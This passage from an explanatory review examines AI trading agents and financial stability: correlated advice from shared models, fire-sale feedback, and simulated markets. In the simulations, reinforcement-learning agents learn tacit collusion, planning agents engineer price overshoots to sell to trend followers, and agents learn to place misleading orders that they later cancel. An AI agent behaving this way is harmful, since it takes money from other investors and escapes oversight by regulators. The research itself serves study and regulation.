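r = (1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)

where h is the share of an opinion that comes from the client's circumstances, c is the share of the rest that all models have in common, and H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. For H, Kohli takes 0.66 from figures on chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the market. The value of c, 0.48, comes from Ross and colleagues' measurements of language models. With h at 0.4, r is 0.49, and millions of clients amount to about 2.0 independent investors. Even if every client used a different provider, H would be zero but r would still be 0.29, equivalent to 3.5 investors. This is the floor that a shared model, or several similar ones, puts under correlation.

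The exact number is less certain than the existence of a floor. Kohli gives no measurement of h, and if h were 0.9, the top of the range used elsewhere in the paper, the equivalent number at today's concentration would be about 12.

Kohli applies the same feedback formula to liquidation, in different notation. The gain is the product of the share of the market that agents manage, the fraction of those agents that run the same risk rule, the sales per unit of price fall, and the price effect of each sale. Setting the gain to 1 gives a critical market share, above which cascades would not stop. Kohli found no such threshold within the range of plausible values, because the square-root law limits each round of selling. The threshold is sensitive to how liquidity behaves, though. When Kohli made price impact rise more sharply under stress, one of three simulated economies collapsed.

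Without a threshold, damage still grew with adoption. Kohli measures damage by how far the agents' own trading pushes the index down over five days, in the worst 1% of cases. At the chatbot market's concentration, this was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Most of the damage came from many agents selling at once, and later rounds of selling seem to have added little. Even in a harsher version, with linear price impact and risk rules for every agent, the estimated gain reached only 0.06, which would enlarge a shock by about 6%.

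Concentration among model providers made no clear difference to these market-wide falls. Replacing today's providers with ten equal ones changed the measure by 0.2%, with a margin of error of 5 points. Kohli attributes this to the fact that opinions about shares mostly move money from one share to another, so agents that agree sell some shares to buy others. The whole market falls when the agents all cut risk together, which the risk rules make them do in the simulation.

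The harm from a single provider's failure depended heavily on its market share. When Kohli fed false bad news to all the agents on one provider for five days, the index fell by as much as 1.05% if that provider served 80% of the agents, compared with 0.19% if it served 10%. When the false news reached every provider, the index fell by about 1.2% regardless of their market shares.

Kohli also concludes that similar models cause crowding in individual shares, but the results are mixed. When agents acted more strongly on their opinions, extreme five-day moves of single shares relative to the market grew from about 3.3% to 4.5%. Using ten equal providers reduced those moves by only 5%, while tailoring opinions more closely to clients reduced them by 15%. The floor helps explain the difference, since ten equal providers would lower r only from 0.49 to 0.32.

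These findings depend on Kohli's design, in which the foundation model supplies opinions and a separate rule decides when to cut risk, so switching provider does not change the rule. If language models decided when to leave the market, a shared model could synchronise that decision too. As Kohli acknowledges, none of the simulated agents is a language model. The work is also a single-author preprint, and its results cannot yet be checked against data on real agents.

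Measures aimed at the risk rules worked best, as that division would suggest. Varying the volatility targets and loss limits between agents reduced the worst falls by 52%, and spreading each sale over five days reduced them by 24%. Combining both measures with a cap on the agents' trading reduced them by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients. Varying the rules helped most against volatility targets, because all the agents see the same volatility and slower selling does not change what they see. Slower selling helped most against loss limits, which trigger large sales all at once.

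### Microseconds and minutes

Several lessons from rule-based trading involve speed, which creates two separate dangers. One is the race to trade first, which microseconds can decide and which the High Frequency Traders of 2010 often won. A learning agent with a small neural network can compete, but a language model is far too slow, so lessons about these races do not apply directly to language models.

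The other danger is a reaction that finishes before people can intervene, which can happen even when it takes minutes. In the 45 minutes of Knight's breakdown, an agent that needs 30 seconds per decision could have made 90 decisions. Danielsson's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* describes a bank whose AI may act before its chief executive can call the central bank. Danielsson forecasts that crises that used to unfold over days or weeks will take minutes or hours, but the column gives no measurements of how fast such systems respond.

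A slow agent that directs a fast execution program may spend a minute reading a news report and then order a sale, which the program completes in seconds. The sale starts a minute later but takes no longer to complete. If a hundred agents receive the same report at once and each takes 30 to 90 seconds to respond, their orders all arrive within the same minute. The delay can also do harm, because an agent that bases its decision on the 10:00 price may send its order after other agents' sales have moved the market.

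Whether a trader counts as fast depends on how long buyers need to return. Kohli's simulation uses daily steps, so microseconds play no part in it, but Kohli was able to test slower reactions. The comparison was with an older kind of automated adviser that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The agents, which checked risk daily and traded immediately, caused worst-case falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large. The comparison uses three runs and has a wide margin of error, but it separates the effect of reaction speed from that of advice quality, which is rarely possible in real markets.

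The length of the crisis matters for the same reason. Kohli replayed past share prices with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the fall of early 2020 by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and bought back as volatility subsided, and the market's lowest point was 1.5 percentage points higher than without them.

### How alike will the new agents be?

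Some of the best-known warnings concern r. Gary Gensler, who later chaired the SEC, and Lily Bailey wrote *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) before large language models were in wide use. They argue that broad adoption of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, may make financial firms more uniform and more closely connected. One reason is that "models built on the same datasets are likely to generate highly correlated predictions", as MIT Sloan quotes them. Another is what they call the apprentice effect, in which people who trained together build similar models. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) adds a third reason. Regulatory limits on what models may do could push firms towards the same behaviour, and towards the few large providers that look safest to a regulator.

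Gensler has also linked the new risk to past flash crashes, which he blames partly on herding and crowding in high-frequency trading, as quoted in OMFIF's *Risks around AI and algorithmic convergence are causing ‘regulatory gaps’* (2024). The trading records from May 2010 support a narrower version of this claim, because they show that the fast traders all kept their positions small, but not that those traders shared models or data.

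Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) raise a similar concern on economic grounds in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*. Building AI for finance takes computing power, skilled staff and data, and large firms can spread those costs over more customers. This favours a few big vendors, whose clients come to see risk in the same way. They propose that authorities run several systems from different vendors, trained on different data. Kohli's results suggest that this would help against an error at one vendor, but much less against errors common to all of them.

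Their second argument holds even if the models differ. They separate exogenous risk, which statisticians can estimate from past prices, from endogenous risk, which arises when market participants react to one another. In a made-up example of endogenous risk, a bank can sell an asset now and lose $3 million. If it waits, it loses $1 million when other banks also wait, but $10 million when they sell first. Selling is the better choice if the bank thinks the chance of a general sale exceeds 2 in 9, or about 22%. If every bank expects calm, they all wait, and if every bank expects a run, they all sell, so either expectation proves right and no bank makes a mistake. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to have the same problem with each other as people do. Past data would help little in learning which outcome to expect, since a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only one year out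 of 43.

In a later paper, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) conclude that AI makes crises faster and more severe, and that the likelihood of a crisis depends on how well the authorities engage with the technology. According to Kohli's summary, the causes are common data, speed and the incentive to act as others do.

The main counterargument is that capable agents may dampen shocks. In the feedback formula, an agent that buys when prices fall makes S smaller. If some traders sell $60 million for each 1% fall while others buy $20 million, the net S is $40 million, and a 1% shock lowers prices by 2.5% instead of 10%. A few patient buyers therefore make the most difference when a market is close to the threshold. Ross and colleagues found something like this in a simulated market, where prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language-model traders replaced traders who acted at random.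 The benefit disappeared when all the language models received the same misleading commentary.

Danielsson accepts that AI will often steady the market. When a shock is small, the profitable response is to buy, and AI systems will quickly agree on that and stop prices from falling further. When a shock is large enough that survival depends on getting out, they will agree just as quickly on selling. The sign of S therefore depends on the size of the shock. A supervisor who watched these agents in a calm year would see them buy every dip and would learn nothing about what they would do in a crash.

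Frazier reports that the economist Tyler Cowen doubts the agents will stay alike. Cowen expects more models and more varied trading strategies, because firms with distinctive models should do better for their clients. Adaptive agents could strengthen this effect by abandoning a strategy once too many others follow it. But more models would lower r only if they also disagree more. In Kohli's formula, extra providers reduce H but don't change c. The profit motive is not a reliable safeguard either, since the quantitative funds of 2007 had the same reason to differ and apparently still held many of the same shares.

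## Simulated markets of reinforcement-learning traders

The formulas for feedback and crowding take each trader's response to prices as given. A learning agent works out its own response, and when several agents learn in one market, each faces conditions that the others keep changing. Theory is of limited help because, as Goldstein (2026) points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, economists built their notions of equilibrium for rational people and have not established them for large learning algorithms. Market data do not help much either, because they do not show which firm uses which algorithm. Some economists have therefore put learning agents into artificial markets and recorded what they learned to do. In several of these experiments, the agents colluded or manipulated prices, although nobody had programmed them to.

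### Two speculators who know the value

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a new asset appears every period and expires at the end of it. The asset's value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Two speculators know the value before they trade, while noise traders buy or sell at random. A third group of investors ignores news about the value, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed which. It then sets a price that stays close to the asset's value and keeps its own holdings small.

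With the paper's baseline settings, each unit of net buying by speculators and noise traders raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose that the asset is worth 2 this period. Leaving noise aside, the paper's formulas give these outcomes:

| What the speculators do | Units bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit | 167 each | 1.67 | 55.6 each |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 125 each | 1.50 | 62.5 each |
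| One holds back and the other takes advantage | 125 and 188 | 1.63 | 46.9 and 70.3 |

Both speculators earn more when they both buy less, because the price stays further below 2. But each would earn even more by buying 188 units while the other buys only 125. Two people in this position who could not talk to each other would find it hard to keep buying 125.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with two Q-learning agents, each with its own table of Q-values. Each agent observes the previous period's price and asset value, along with the current asset value. With 31 price levels, 10 possible asset values and 15 order sizes, each table has 46,500 entries. The agents trade almost at random at first, but the chance of a random order shrinks each time the same asset value recurs, and falls below 1% after about nine million occurrences. The market maker also adapts, re-estimating its pricing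 rule from recent trading. A run ends once both agents' preferred choices have stayed the same for a million periods in a row, and each experiment consists of 1,000 runs.

The paper is a working paper, which Dou and colleagues list as under revision for the *American Economic Review*.

### Collusion through punishment

When noise was low, both agents learned to trade cautiously as long as the last price had moved only moderately in response to the asset's value. After a larger move, they both traded aggressively for a while, which reduced both agents' profits. This reaction to past prices kept them cautious. Economists call it a price-trigger strategy, because a price beyond some threshold sets off the aggressive trading that serves as punishment.

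In the example, a speculator that stops colluding earns 70.3 instead of 62.5, an immediate gain of 7.8. It is then punished with open competition, which costs it 6.9 each period. The simulated agents count a profit one period away at 95% of its full value, so one period of punishment costs them 6.6 in present value and two periods cost 12.9. Two periods of certain punishment are therefore enough to make it unprofitable to stop colluding.

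The agents learned this without any concept of punishment. While both still traded mostly at random, large orders earned the most, so they came to have the highest values in both agents' tables. As random trading faded, the agents used large orders against each other, and the profits from those orders fell to the competitive level. Through occasional experiments, each agent then learned that small orders earned more when the last price had moved only moderately. Once both traded cautiously in that situation, prices kept moving moderately and the situation recurred. After a large price move, large orders still had the highest value in each table, so the agents chose them, a reaction an economist would call punishment.

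Price-trigger collusion only works if traders can tell from prices what the other trader did. In the example, deviating from the collusive strategy raises the price from 1.50 to 1.63. In the low-noise experiments, a typical burst of random orders moves the price by about 0.0002, so the rise is easy to detect. In the high-noise experiments, it moves the price by about 0.2, more than deviating does, so a price of 1.63 is no longer good evidence that the other trader deviated. Dou and colleagues prove that price-trigger collusion is impossible when noise is high enough.

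They also prove it impossible when few investors ignore the news. The market maker then cares mainly about pricing accurately and studies the order flow closely for information. The two speculators must trade cautiously just to hide what they know, so prices carry too little information for either to monitor the other.

More speculators make collusion harder too. A member of a two-trader cartel that stops colluding raises its profit by 12.5% for one period, and by the same formulas a member of a ten-trader cartel would triple its profit. In the simulations, collusion weakened as the number of speculators grew.

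### Collusion through bad luck

When noise was high, the agents still earned more than competitive traders would, but for a different reason. Goldstein and his co-authors call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

Noise affects the profits of large orders most. If noise traders buy 100 units, they raise the price by 0.2, which costs a speculator buying 167 units about 33 and one buying 125 units only 25. Suppose an agent's large order is worth 56 on average and its small order 50. A run of bad luck might push the agent's estimate for the large order down to 45. The agent then prefers the small order and rarely tries the large one again, so the estimate stays wrong. If good luck had pushed the estimate up to 65 instead, the agent would have placed the large order repeatedly, and the results would have brought the estimate back to 56. Because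 underestimates tend to last while overestimates get corrected, over millions of periods the agents drop aggressive strategies that were worth keeping. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. If both agents make the same mistake, they share the profits of a cartel.

In theory, this kind of collusion can exist at any level of noise, even when no investors ignore the news and the market maker prices the asset as accurately as the orders allow. But in the results that Goldstein charts, the agents' profits were above the competitive level only when noise was low or high, not in between.

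Shared error can also come from sources other than noise. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses algorithms that repeatedly choose between cooperating and competing, in a game where competing always gives the individual a higher payoff. The algorithms have no memory of past prices, so they cannot learn to punish a rival for competing. Suppose both are cooperating. Each tries competing now and then, finds that the payoff is high, and eventually one switches. The other soon follows, and both learn that the payoff from competing is low when everyone does it. Because they seldom cooperate during this spell, their estimates of the payoff from cooperating hardly change and still reflect the period when both cooperated. Both drift back to cooperating, and the cycle starts again. The algorithms experiment independently, but their errors become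 linked because each one's payoff depends on what the other does.

Banchio and Mantegazza find that this kind of collusion depends on algorithms learning slowly about actions they seldom take. Algorithms avoid it if they update their estimates of every action at the same speed, or if they also estimate what the actions they did not take would have earned. The collusion is therefore partly a design fault that a developer can look for and remove.

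A firm may have a reason to fix the mistake in its own agent, because it can earn 70.3 instead of 62.5 if the other agent keeps holding back. Collusion through punishment does not have this weakness, because the other agents react when one deviates. Collusion based on shared mistakes therefore looks more fragile in a market where firms keep improving their agents. This reasoning assumes that firms notice the mistake, which they may not do if their agents earn more than the competitive profit.

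### What collusion costs other investors

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards that of a perfect cartel:

Δ = (π_C − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π_C is the speculators' actual profit, π_N their profit under competition and π_M their profit as a cartel. A Δ of 0 means full competition, and a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel. In the simulations, a higher Δ went with lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger gaps between price and value, however the collusion arose.

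In this example, a perfect cartel raises the speculators' profits by 12.5%, but it widens the gap between price and value by half, from 0.33 to 0.50. The paper measures how informative prices are by comparing the variation in speculators' orders with the variation in noise traders' orders, and the cartel reduces this measure by 44%. Investors who ignore the news are on the other side of most of these trades. They sell an asset worth 2 for 1.50, when they would have received 1.67 under competition.

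Less noise strengthens collusion through punishment but weakens collusion through over-pruning, so a reform that makes prices easier to read could encourage the first kind while reducing the second. The speculators' patience matters only for collusion through punishment, because those that care little about future profits are harder to deter but can still over-prune.

### Collusion without intent

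Neither route requires any intent to collude. Each agent tracks its situation, its own orders and its own profits, and its table contains no representation of other traders. The developers' instructions would also look innocent, since they amount to maximising the firm's own profit.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually look for evidence of communication (Dorner 2021, *Algorithmic collusion*). Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour instead, which avoids the question of agreement. In their definition, traders collude if they earn more than the competitive profit and each could gain briefly by deviating from the pattern at the others' expense.

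Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, asking how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers rule out any agreement, communication or intent. The objection has some merit for over-pruning, since Dou and colleagues accept that an earlier definition, which treats punishment as essential, might not count it as collusion. But investors who sell at 1.50 lose the same amount whether or not this is called collusion. The label matters more for enforcement, because a law against agreements cannot cover either route, and a law against punishment strategies would miss over-pruning.

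Trading records would show the low volume and unusual profits, but not whether an agent holds back because it expects punishment or because it learned badly. To find out, investigators would have to run the agent on prices that suggest another trader has stopped holding back, and see whether it starts trading aggressively.

### How long learning takes

The main objection to these experiments is that the agents are few, simple and extremely slow to learn. In Dou and colleagues' experiments, runs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period a minute during trading hours, even 20 million periods would take about 200 years.

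The same problem appeared earlier in studies of algorithms that set shop prices. Experiments by Calvano and co-authors in 2020 helped establish that Q-learning agents can learn to collude, but the agents needed about a million periods, which is more than a century at one price change an hour. Dorner argued in 2021 that simple simulated markets let researchers use simple algorithms, which avoid many of the difficulties of machine learning in real applications. He concluded that it was probably too early to change competition law for self-learning algorithms.

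Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, explains why Q-learning is so slow and tests a more modern method in the same kind of market that Calvano and co-authors used in 2020. Two firms sell competing products, set their prices every period, and see only each other's prices and their own profits. In the Calvano study, each agent's table had 3,375 entries. Visiting each entry 20 times would take 67,500 periods, but agents cannot learn to collude while their rivals set prices at random, because a random rival never punishes anything. They need many more periods in which both mostly use what they have learned.

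Frick's agents use soft actor-critic, in which one neural network, the critic, estimates how much each price is worth and another, the actor, chooses the price. When the agent learns something about one price, its estimates for nearby prices change too, whereas Q-learning with a table updates only the entry for that price. The agent also experiments more where its estimates are more uncertain.

These agents could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years at one price an hour. In 36% of cases, they had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable for either agent. The 36% is a share of simulations in Frick's abstract but a share of tested deviations by single agents in the introduction, so it is better read as a rough figure than a precise rate. Where punishment did not support the high prices, an agent could typically gain only hundredths of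 a percent by departing from them, which gives a learning agent little reason to do so.

Frick's result weakens the objection about speed, at least for price-setting. Trading decisions are also more frequent, and at one a minute, 50,000 periods take about half a year. This is only a rough guide, because Frick's market has two identical firms, predictable demand and no noise, while a securities market has many traders and a lot of noise. Frick also warns that no learning method of this kind is guaranteed to settle on a stable strategy when several agents learn at once.

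Training in a simulator is another way around the slowness, because a simulator can run billions of periods without any time passing in the market. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds already do it. But the firm's agent would then have learned alongside imitations of its rivals, whereas Dou and colleagues' agents learned together, each adjusting to the other. It is an open question whether agents trained separately would recognise each other's habits when they first met in a real market. Selection could add to the risk of collusion, because a firm that trains a hundred agents in a simulator containing other learning agents and keeps the most profitable will tend to keep those that have learned to collude.

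The small number of agents remains a serious limitation. Dou and colleagues' baseline has two informed speculators, and their results weaken as more join. The simulations also leave out borrowing, changing regulations and competitors who redesign their agents every few months. Still, Dou and colleagues found collusion across a broad range of learning rates and exploration speeds, and when the market maker used Q-learning. They report that richer information, such as a longer history of prices, strengthened collusion through punishment. Better-informed agents will therefore not necessarily compete harder.

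Goldstein thinks doubts about whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory matter less for algorithms than for people, because an algorithm does not know it is in an experiment. This addresses only one of those doubts. A Q-learning agent will follow the same procedure in a real market, but what it learns depends on who else is trading and how noisy prices are, both of which the experimenters set in the simulation.

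The closest evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In a 2023 study that Frick summarises, Assad and co-authors found that stations' average profit margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had also adopted pricing algorithms. When only one station adopted them, margins did not change significantly. The increase took a couple of years, which is consistent with the programs having to learn. Public petrol prices and the small number of local sellers make collusion easier, so the finding does not show how common it would be among share traders.

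Simulations can show that a behaviour arises from ordinary learning with an ordinary profit motive, and which conditions encourage it, but not how often it will arise in real markets. A share of runs, such as Frick's 36%, comes from one algorithm in one artificial market. Using it to estimate the probability in real trading would require knowing how many firms use such agents and how closely their markets resemble the simulated one.

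### Learning to move prices

Colluding speculators trade too little, but agents that plan ahead can learn to trade too much and then reverse their positions, which is a greater danger to market stability.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji study planning agents in a second working paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Knowledge at Wharton publicised it in October 2026 in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*. Goldstein describes the ordinary Q-learning agents of the first paper as reactive, because they only adjust to outcomes they have already experienced. The planning agents use coupled Q-learning, which gives them some structure for anticipating events and planning accordingly, so they can take account of how an order today will change the market they trade in later.

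The simulated market also contains trend followers, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Arbitrageurs have only limited capacity to trade against prices that have moved too far. When good news raises the asset's value, the planning agents buy more than the news justifies, pushing the price above the new value, and the trend followers buy too. The agents then sell to them, and the price falls back to the asset's value. The same strategy works in reverse after bad news.

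In a made-up example, news raises an asset's value from 10 to 11. Two agents buy 1,000 units each at an average of 10.80, and trend followers then push the price up to 12. The agents sell at an average of 11.60 as the price falls, making 800 each. The trend followers who bought near the top lose money, because the asset is worth only 11.

Neither the reactive agents nor speculators who maximised their immediate profit produced this pattern. According to Goldstein, the planning agents coordinated without communicating, through a mechanism that resembles the price-trigger strategies but is more complex. Each agent has to join the buying and then not sell too early, and an agent that sold first would take profit from the others.

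Many rule-based algorithms also follow trends, buying when prices rise, as the fast traders of 2010 did. Anyone can study such rules by trading and observing the response. A fixed rule cannot adapt when someone exploits it. Reinforcement-learning traders could therefore learn to use these algorithms' predictable responses.

In the feedback formula, the trend followers raise S, the amount that traders sell for each 1% fall in the price. The planning agents add to the first shock and gain from the later rounds. The formula assumed that the shock came from outside the market, but these agents cause part of it deliberately, in the sense that their trading policy includes it as a step towards profit.

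Agents might also learn to manipulate the market by placing misleading orders. Traders treat the number of shares waiting in the order book as a sign of where the price will go, so somebody who places large orders without intending to trade can give a false impression of demand. Cartea and co-authors have studied learning algorithms that learn to place such orders. To learn this, an agent needs permission to place and cancel orders, a reward for good prices, and other traders who respond to the order book. It does not need a concept of deception. If its trades go better after it places certain orders that it later cancels, its estimate of the value of placing those orders will rise.

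When a rule-based algorithm places misleading orders, investigators can treat its code as evidence of what the programmer wanted, because the programmer wrote that instruction. A learning agent's code may contain only a reward and a list of permitted actions, so investigators have to look for manipulation in the pattern of its orders and cancellations.

### Whether stress can pay

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), it warned that trading models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely. The committee also thought that models might learn to exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies, or to collude, without their managers intending it or knowing about it. It presented these as future possibilities, noting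 that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use.

The warning is a hypothesis with three parts. Agents must be able to affect whether stress occurs, they must profit from it, and their learning must link that profit to the earlier actions that helped cause the stress. Dou and colleagues' simulations support the third part and some of the first. Their reactive agents learned that the price they caused in one period affected their profits in the next. Their planning agents created a rise and fall in prices because the whole sequence was profitable.

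A bubble in a single simulated asset is much smaller than a market-wide crisis. Goldstein's account of the planning experiments describes neither a loss of liquidity across many securities, as in the Flash Crash, nor forced sales by funds that had borrowed, as in August 2007. The agents may also have unusual influence on prices, since a few speculators dominate informed trading in the model. A firm with 1% of the trading in a large market would find it much harder to start a crisis, and would have to share the profits with everyone else positioned for one.

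Traders must also survive market stress to profit from it. In August 2007, a trader with spare cash could have profited from buying at the bottom, while one that had borrowed too much might have had to sell there. An agent trained without borrowing limits might learn that stress is profitable, even though the same event would ruin the firm that deploys it.

The reward also matters. Hendricks and Wilcox's agent ignored risk because its reward left risk out. Similarly, if an agent is rewarded only for profit, nothing in its reward offsets the gains from a volatile market. Adding the risk to its own firm would still leave out other traders' losses.

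Exploration adds a separate danger. An agent can learn how much it would earn in a crisis only by experiencing one, in a simulator or in the market. Dou and colleagues' agents began by trading almost at random for millions of periods. A firm would be reckless to allow that with real money, but an agent that keeps learning after deployment still places some orders to find out what happens. If many agents do so in a thin market, one may discover by accident that a falling price makes other traders sell, and its later orders will reflect that.

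## Market experiments with language-model traders

The learning agents in the simulated markets needed millions of practice periods, but a language model can make a plausible trade on its first attempt because its training text covers markets extensively. Researchers can therefore describe a market in a prompt, have the model choose trades and use those choices to set the price. Most of these experiments repeat older ones that economists ran with people, so the results can be compared with human ones. Language models trade more sensibly than finance professionals in some of the experiments, but push prices to many times what an asset is worth in others.

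### A run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, compare learning agents with language-model agents directly. Their working paper, which the European Central Bank (ECB) published, puts both into the same game. Fifty investors each hold one share of a fund, and 30 of them decide whether to redeem (cash in their share) or stay until the fund's investments mature. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that money early, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. With W investors redeeming, each one who stays receives

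(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the economic fundamentals. In the basic version, every investor knows θ.

At θ = 0.6, the better choice depends on what the others do. Staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 do. Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when θ is above about 0.77. Between those values, everyone redeeming and everyone staying are both stable outcomes, as with banks that sell only because they expect other banks to sell.

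Anand and colleagues trained 30 Q-learning agents for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. The chance that an agent chose at random fell to 37% after 100,000 rounds and below 1% by the end. The language-model agents were 30 separate calls to DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each call received the same prompt, with the randomness setting at zero.

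Both the learning agents and the language-model agents made the right choice when fundamentals (θ) were very weak or very strong. In the middle range, the learning agents all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. Staying breaks even at that level if each of the other agents is equally likely to redeem or stay. Some language-model agents redeemed in the middle range while others stayed.

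Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. The fund now earns its full return with probability θ and otherwise pays nothing to those who stayed. The average payoff is unchanged, so an investor who cares only about averages should act as before. The language-model agents did so, but the learning agents came to redeem at almost every level of fundamentals, including levels where staying was better whatever the others did. Staying was fully stable only at θ = 1, where the fund cannot default.

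### How bad luck taught the learning agents to run

When θ = 0.8 and nobody else redeems, staying pays 2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.6. Each result moves an agent's estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff, so each default cuts the estimate by a tenth. Five defaults in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the 1 that redeeming always pays, so the agent switches to redeeming. The chance of five in a row is about 1 in 3,000, but if training covers the 25 levels of fundamentals evenly, the agent meets this level 20,000 times.

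After an agent switches to redeeming, it updates its estimate of the payoff from staying only when it happens to stay at random, which it does less and less often. Other agents make recovery harder, because a default lowers the estimates of everybody who stayed, all at once, and staying pays less as more agents redeem. If all the others redeem, the average payoff from staying at θ = 0.8 is only 1.05, and a single default pushes an accurate estimate below 1.

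Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Bad luck early in training is only part of the explanation, because at some levels of fundamentals the share of agents redeeming rose gradually throughout training, as defaults accumulated and random choices became rarer.

Over-pruning in Dou and colleagues' simulations was a similar mistake, but it raised the agents' profits. The mistake here leaves each investor with 1 instead of 1.6. Anand and colleagues call this outcome a "lose-lose" equilibrium in their summary for a wider audience, the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026).

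### Why the language models disagreed

Each language-model agent made one decision from a description of the game, so it had no losses to learn from. In their written reasoning, the agents compared average payoffs and calculated almost exactly how many others would have to redeem before staying was no longer worthwhile (for example, 20 at θ = 0.6).

In the middle range, this number is of little use unless an agent can predict what the others will do, and the prompt gave no basis for a prediction. At θ = 0.55, some agents stayed because they expected the others to settle on the outcome that was best for everybody. Other agents redeemed because they expected caution from the rest, treated the rest's choices as a coin toss, or planned for the worst case. Anand and colleagues attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between calls, which were enough to switch the model from one reasonable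 argument to another.

Less accurate information made the language-model agents more predictable. When each agent received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, all 30 reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off and stay otherwise. They reasoned the same way but had different readings, so at θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed. The same noise made the learning agents redeem more often than theory predicts, because those with low readings left and reduced the payoff for the rest.

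### Lessons about automation and lessons about agents

The investors in this game were all programs, but the trial-and-error learners and the language models failed in different ways. Both kinds redeemed when fundamentals were weak, and both faced the same feedback, in which each exit makes staying less attractive. That lesson comes from the structure of the fund and would also hold for rule-based programs and people. The learners ran on a sound fund because they learned by trial and error with shrinking exploration, while the language models redeemed unpredictably because they had to guess one another's beliefs. A program with a written instruction to redeem below 0.56 would have neither problem.

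Economists expect runs to get worse as a fund's assets become more costly to sell, and this held more consistently for the language-model agents than for the learning agents. The language-model agents' excess redemptions rose with that cost, much as theory predicts. The learning agents followed the theory in the simplest version of the game, but once default risk or noisy readings were added, the effect of the cost depended on how the two combined.

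The result also matters for testing. The learning agents would have passed a test without defaults and failed one with identical average payoffs.

One group had half a million rounds of experience and the language-model agents had none, so part of the difference between them may come from memory instead of the type of agent. A language-model agent that keeps notes between rounds, as those in DX Terminal Pro did, might record its losses and become too cautious in the same way. The experiment used only one language model and did not let it keep notes.

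### Do language models follow the herd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) asked whether language models copy other traders. They used language models to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders take one turn each, and each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50, and a formula raises it after a purchase and lowers it after a sale.

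Before each trade, every trader states what they would do after a good private signal and after a bad one. Buying on the good signal and selling on the bad one counts as rational. A trader who would make the same trade either way is in an information cascade. The cascade counts as herding if the trade follows the majority of earlier trades, and as contrarian if it goes against that majority.

In the first version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so ignoring the signal is never profitable. In the second, the formula is set for a market where news is unlikely, so it moves the price very little. A trader can then learn more from several purchases in a row than from the price, and herding can be profitable. Hansen and Lee had four models make the decisions: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 70B from Meta and Nova Pro from Amazon. The table shows the average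 across the four models.

| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Herding never pays** | | |
| Followed the signal both ways | 46% | 61% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| **Herding can pay** | | |
| Followed the signal both ways | 51% | 97% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

None of the models' decisions in this baseline were herding. All their cascades in the first version were contrarian.

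The models avoided herding largely because they ignored other traders' decisions. In almost two-thirds of the explanations, the agent calculated the asset's value from its own signal alone. In one session, the price had fallen to 15.52 after a series of sales, and an agent chose to buy even on a bad signal. It reasoned that a 30% chance of 100 is worth 30. But the price already implied a chance of only about 16%, and a bad signal lowers that to about 7%, so the asset was worth roughly 7. The agent was about to overpay because it had treated the other traders' sales as uninformative.

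This habit also cost the models money when herding would have been more profitable, as it was in about 37% of decisions in the second version. Hansen and Lee then changed the prompt to tell the models when herding was the best choice. The models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that tunes its agents for profit would be seeking the same improvement, so the low rate of herding in untuned models is weak evidence about the agents that firms will deploy.

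Hansen and Lee define herding narrowly, as traders setting aside their own information to follow others. They do not address the concern that similar models will react alike to the same news. Each trader in their experiment receives a separate signal, so traders who follow their signals often trade in opposite directions. If they all followed the same earnings report, they would trade in the same direction. The separate signals keep the correlation between orders in the crowding formula low, so the experiment cannot show how high that correlation would be if traders had the same information.

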